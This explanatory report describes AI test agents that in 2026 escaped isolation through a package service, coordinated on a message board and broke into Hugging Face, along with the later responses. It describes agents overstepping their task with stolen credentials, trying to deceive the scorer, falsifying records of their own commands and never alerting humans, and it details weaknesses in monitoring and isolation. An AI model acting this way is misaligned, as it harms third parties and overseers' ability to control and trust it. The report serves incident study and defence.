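Several of these weaknesses occurred together in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, and its staff had the power to stop them. Hugging Face shut the agents out after about two days, and OpenAI took another week to realise that they were its own.

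On 16 July, Hugging Face described the break-in in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined what the agents did and why. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, and most of what is known about those comes from OpenAI.

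### How a test became an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

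Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Some agents given these tasks had enough budget to run for days and began looking for other ways to pass.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal package service. On 8 July, they began using it to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

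On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, and less than 13 hours later they had administrative access to several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Customers seem to have suffered little damage. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test.

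The two August reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to compute the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flags.

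### What failed, by kind

The last column of this table shows where ordinary security practice would have helped, though it might not have guaranteed safety. OpenAI warns against relying on any single control.

| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Would ordinary practice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation and network limits | Agents reached the internet and each other through a service they had permission to use | Partly, because some of the flaws were previously unknown |
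| Credentials | Many test runs shared one login, and Hugging Face users had left keys in public places | Largely |
| Monitoring | Alerts came, but staff missed what the agents' cooperation meant | Partly |
| Attribution | OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July | Partly |
| Intervention | Staff who investigated an alert on 27 June let the test continue | Yes, with a firm rule on when to pause |

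On 9 July, an agent that had already broken out of its container tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service. This resembles the confused deputy problem, because the service could make connections that the agents could not and made them on the agents' behalf. The controls also fell short of a reference monitor, which has to check every route.

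Security updates could not have closed flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI's remedy is to use several independent layers of security, so that an agent that breaks through one still faces another. But installing updates promptly might have helped on 19 July, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own machines through an operating system flaw that was already public.

The shared login, a more ordinary mistake, made the agents harder to tell apart, and in May it let them build an earlier message board without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed it from new test runs on 5 and 6 July. Two days later the agents built another board, for which, according to Wijk and colleagues, they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Least privilege would not have prevented this, because the agents needed those permissions for their work. Someone would have had to notice that the same permissions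 also let agents leave messages for each other.

If Hugging Face had tied each user's credentials to that user's machine, as the invoice firm ties a token to its agent's key, OpenAI's agents could not have used the 14 credentials they found.

OpenAI also failed to remove everything that earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found leftover secret keys and code in the package service's storage and used them to regain administrator rights. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for the tool that monitors OpenAI's systems for attacks. That tool was therefore not safely isolated from the agents on a separate control plane.

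### Ten weeks of warning signs

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The main ones were these:

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training left each other notes in the package service | None described in OpenAI's report |
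| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was not required |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, which had broken down | They took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared login |
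| 7 July | | Cyber tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in the package service | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

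The decision on 27 June to let the run continue was probably the most damaging. The alarm had worked, and the staff who responded had found the right test and seen that its agents were using a message board. They had the causal power to stop the run and much of the knowledge they needed. Nobody at OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym because of the agents' behaviour until 22 days later.

On 5 July, staff seem to have treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. They reported it to the software's maker and repaired the service, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Agents were back on the internet within about a day after the tests resumed.

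Attribution was slow because the agents had used other people's accounts. Hugging Face's records led to its own users and to a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised only from this that both companies were investigating the same incident.

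The Singapore meeting's principle of traceable identity would not have solved this by itself, because an agent that uses a stolen key does not also present its own identifier. The company that runs the agent has to record the agent's outgoing traffic and compare those records with reports of attacks elsewhere.

Hugging Face did better at detection. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. The attack happened on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

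Hugging Face's investigators then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters checked the content of requests and couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Providers could avoid such delays by verifying investigators in advance and giving them a separate right of access.

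### What the agents did together

One agent found the user credentials, another first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and others stored files or tested new routes. No single agent needed all the access or knowledge. OpenAI had designed the isolation for separate agents, but once the agents could share keys, each could use whatever any of them had found. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

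Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The agents also developed their own access rules. They named an "owner" for shared files, asked each other to hold off on an action, and allowed vetoes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures. One agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

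Some of these rules did restrain the agents. One agent had access to an email account and considered writing to a dataset's owner to request access. It proposed this on the board, another agent vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But the board had no authority from OpenAI or Hugging Face, so an approval there did not authorise any action. Similarly, if a firm lets one AI agent approve another's actions, signatures and vetoes provide oversight only if the authority behind them comes from a person.

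Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. Another continued because its "task [was] impossible" and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in about 1,300 transcripts of an agent considering alerting a human, and none did. Some saw no way to report anything. Giving test agents a reporting channel would take little effort, although nobody knows how many would use it.

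Part of this behaviour came from training. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for probing its surroundings or finding an answer by forbidden means. In rare cases, it had also learned to communicate with other agents through improvised channels. Better passwords could have limited what the agents achieved, but they would not have changed what the model had learned.

The agents' lack of malice doesn't settle who is responsible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part either (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), though his company had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI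 under its computer crime law, and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its author's control.

### Records the agents could alter

The agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their own work so that the scorer would not detect their cheating. Some made the record show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

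OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors use a different record. The discrepancy matters because an agent that can change the result of a tool call before the harness records it can put a false entry in the log, and protecting the log afterwards would only preserve that entry.

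The investigation had a related weakness. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The researchers checked what they could and saw no sign of lying, but were not confident they would have detected it. The companies' own accounts also include the broad facts, but the detailed counts, such as how many agents had a particular motive, are less certain.

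### Two other cases from 2026

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August, at least six weeks later, which is much longer than the Hugging Face attack went unnoticed. The case also suggests that an agent can go beyond its task without hundreds of others.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cyber evaluations dating back to April. The breaches were partly due to misconfigured evaluations, a more ordinary cause than at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped by exploiting unknown flaws. Checking the configuration before each test, for instance by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside, might have prevented the breaches. In all three cases, people outside the companies bore the risk of a system they had not agreed to test and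 could not stop.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI first restricted the agents' access by removing the package service from the affected research environment, requiring stronger isolation for each test and initially blocking all outgoing connections. By 23 July, it had shut down the known work involving the family of research models. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and on 29 July it found and stopped another version that the earlier shutdown had missed. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

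The most important lasting change at OpenAI is probably its wider monitoring of action sequences. The monitoring system analyzes an agent's reasoning, tool calls and order of actions for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around a safeguard. It can therefore detect steps that look harmless individually but cause harm together. OpenAI previously used this monitoring mainly for internal coding agents. It is now extending it to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every use of a model connected to tools.

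OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to pause the run on 27 June, when they confirmed that the alert was real but let the run continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

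According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI designed the expanded monitoring after it knew what had happened, so detecting this attack is weaker evidence that the monitor works than detecting a new one would be. The monitor also relies partly on agents revealing their plans in their reasoning. The agents in July tried to falsify their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning. Future agents may hide it, particularly if training rewards those that evade the monitor.

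OpenAI also tested two safeguards that it uses in its public products but had left out of the evaluations. In preliminary experiments, its standard instructions and harness reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in some cases. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident. These results are encouraging for customers, but even a hundredfold reduction may leave too many attackers when agents share what they find. If it had reduced the 700 attackers to seven, one of them could still have posted working credentials for the other agents.

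A further incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements outside the laboratory's replays. According to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

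The network limits had failed again, two months after OpenAI began to strengthen them. OpenAI responded much more cautiously than in June, when staff let a run continue after finding its agents working in the internal network. Whether the new monitoring led to this improvement depends on how soon it raised the alarm and how much the agent had done by then.
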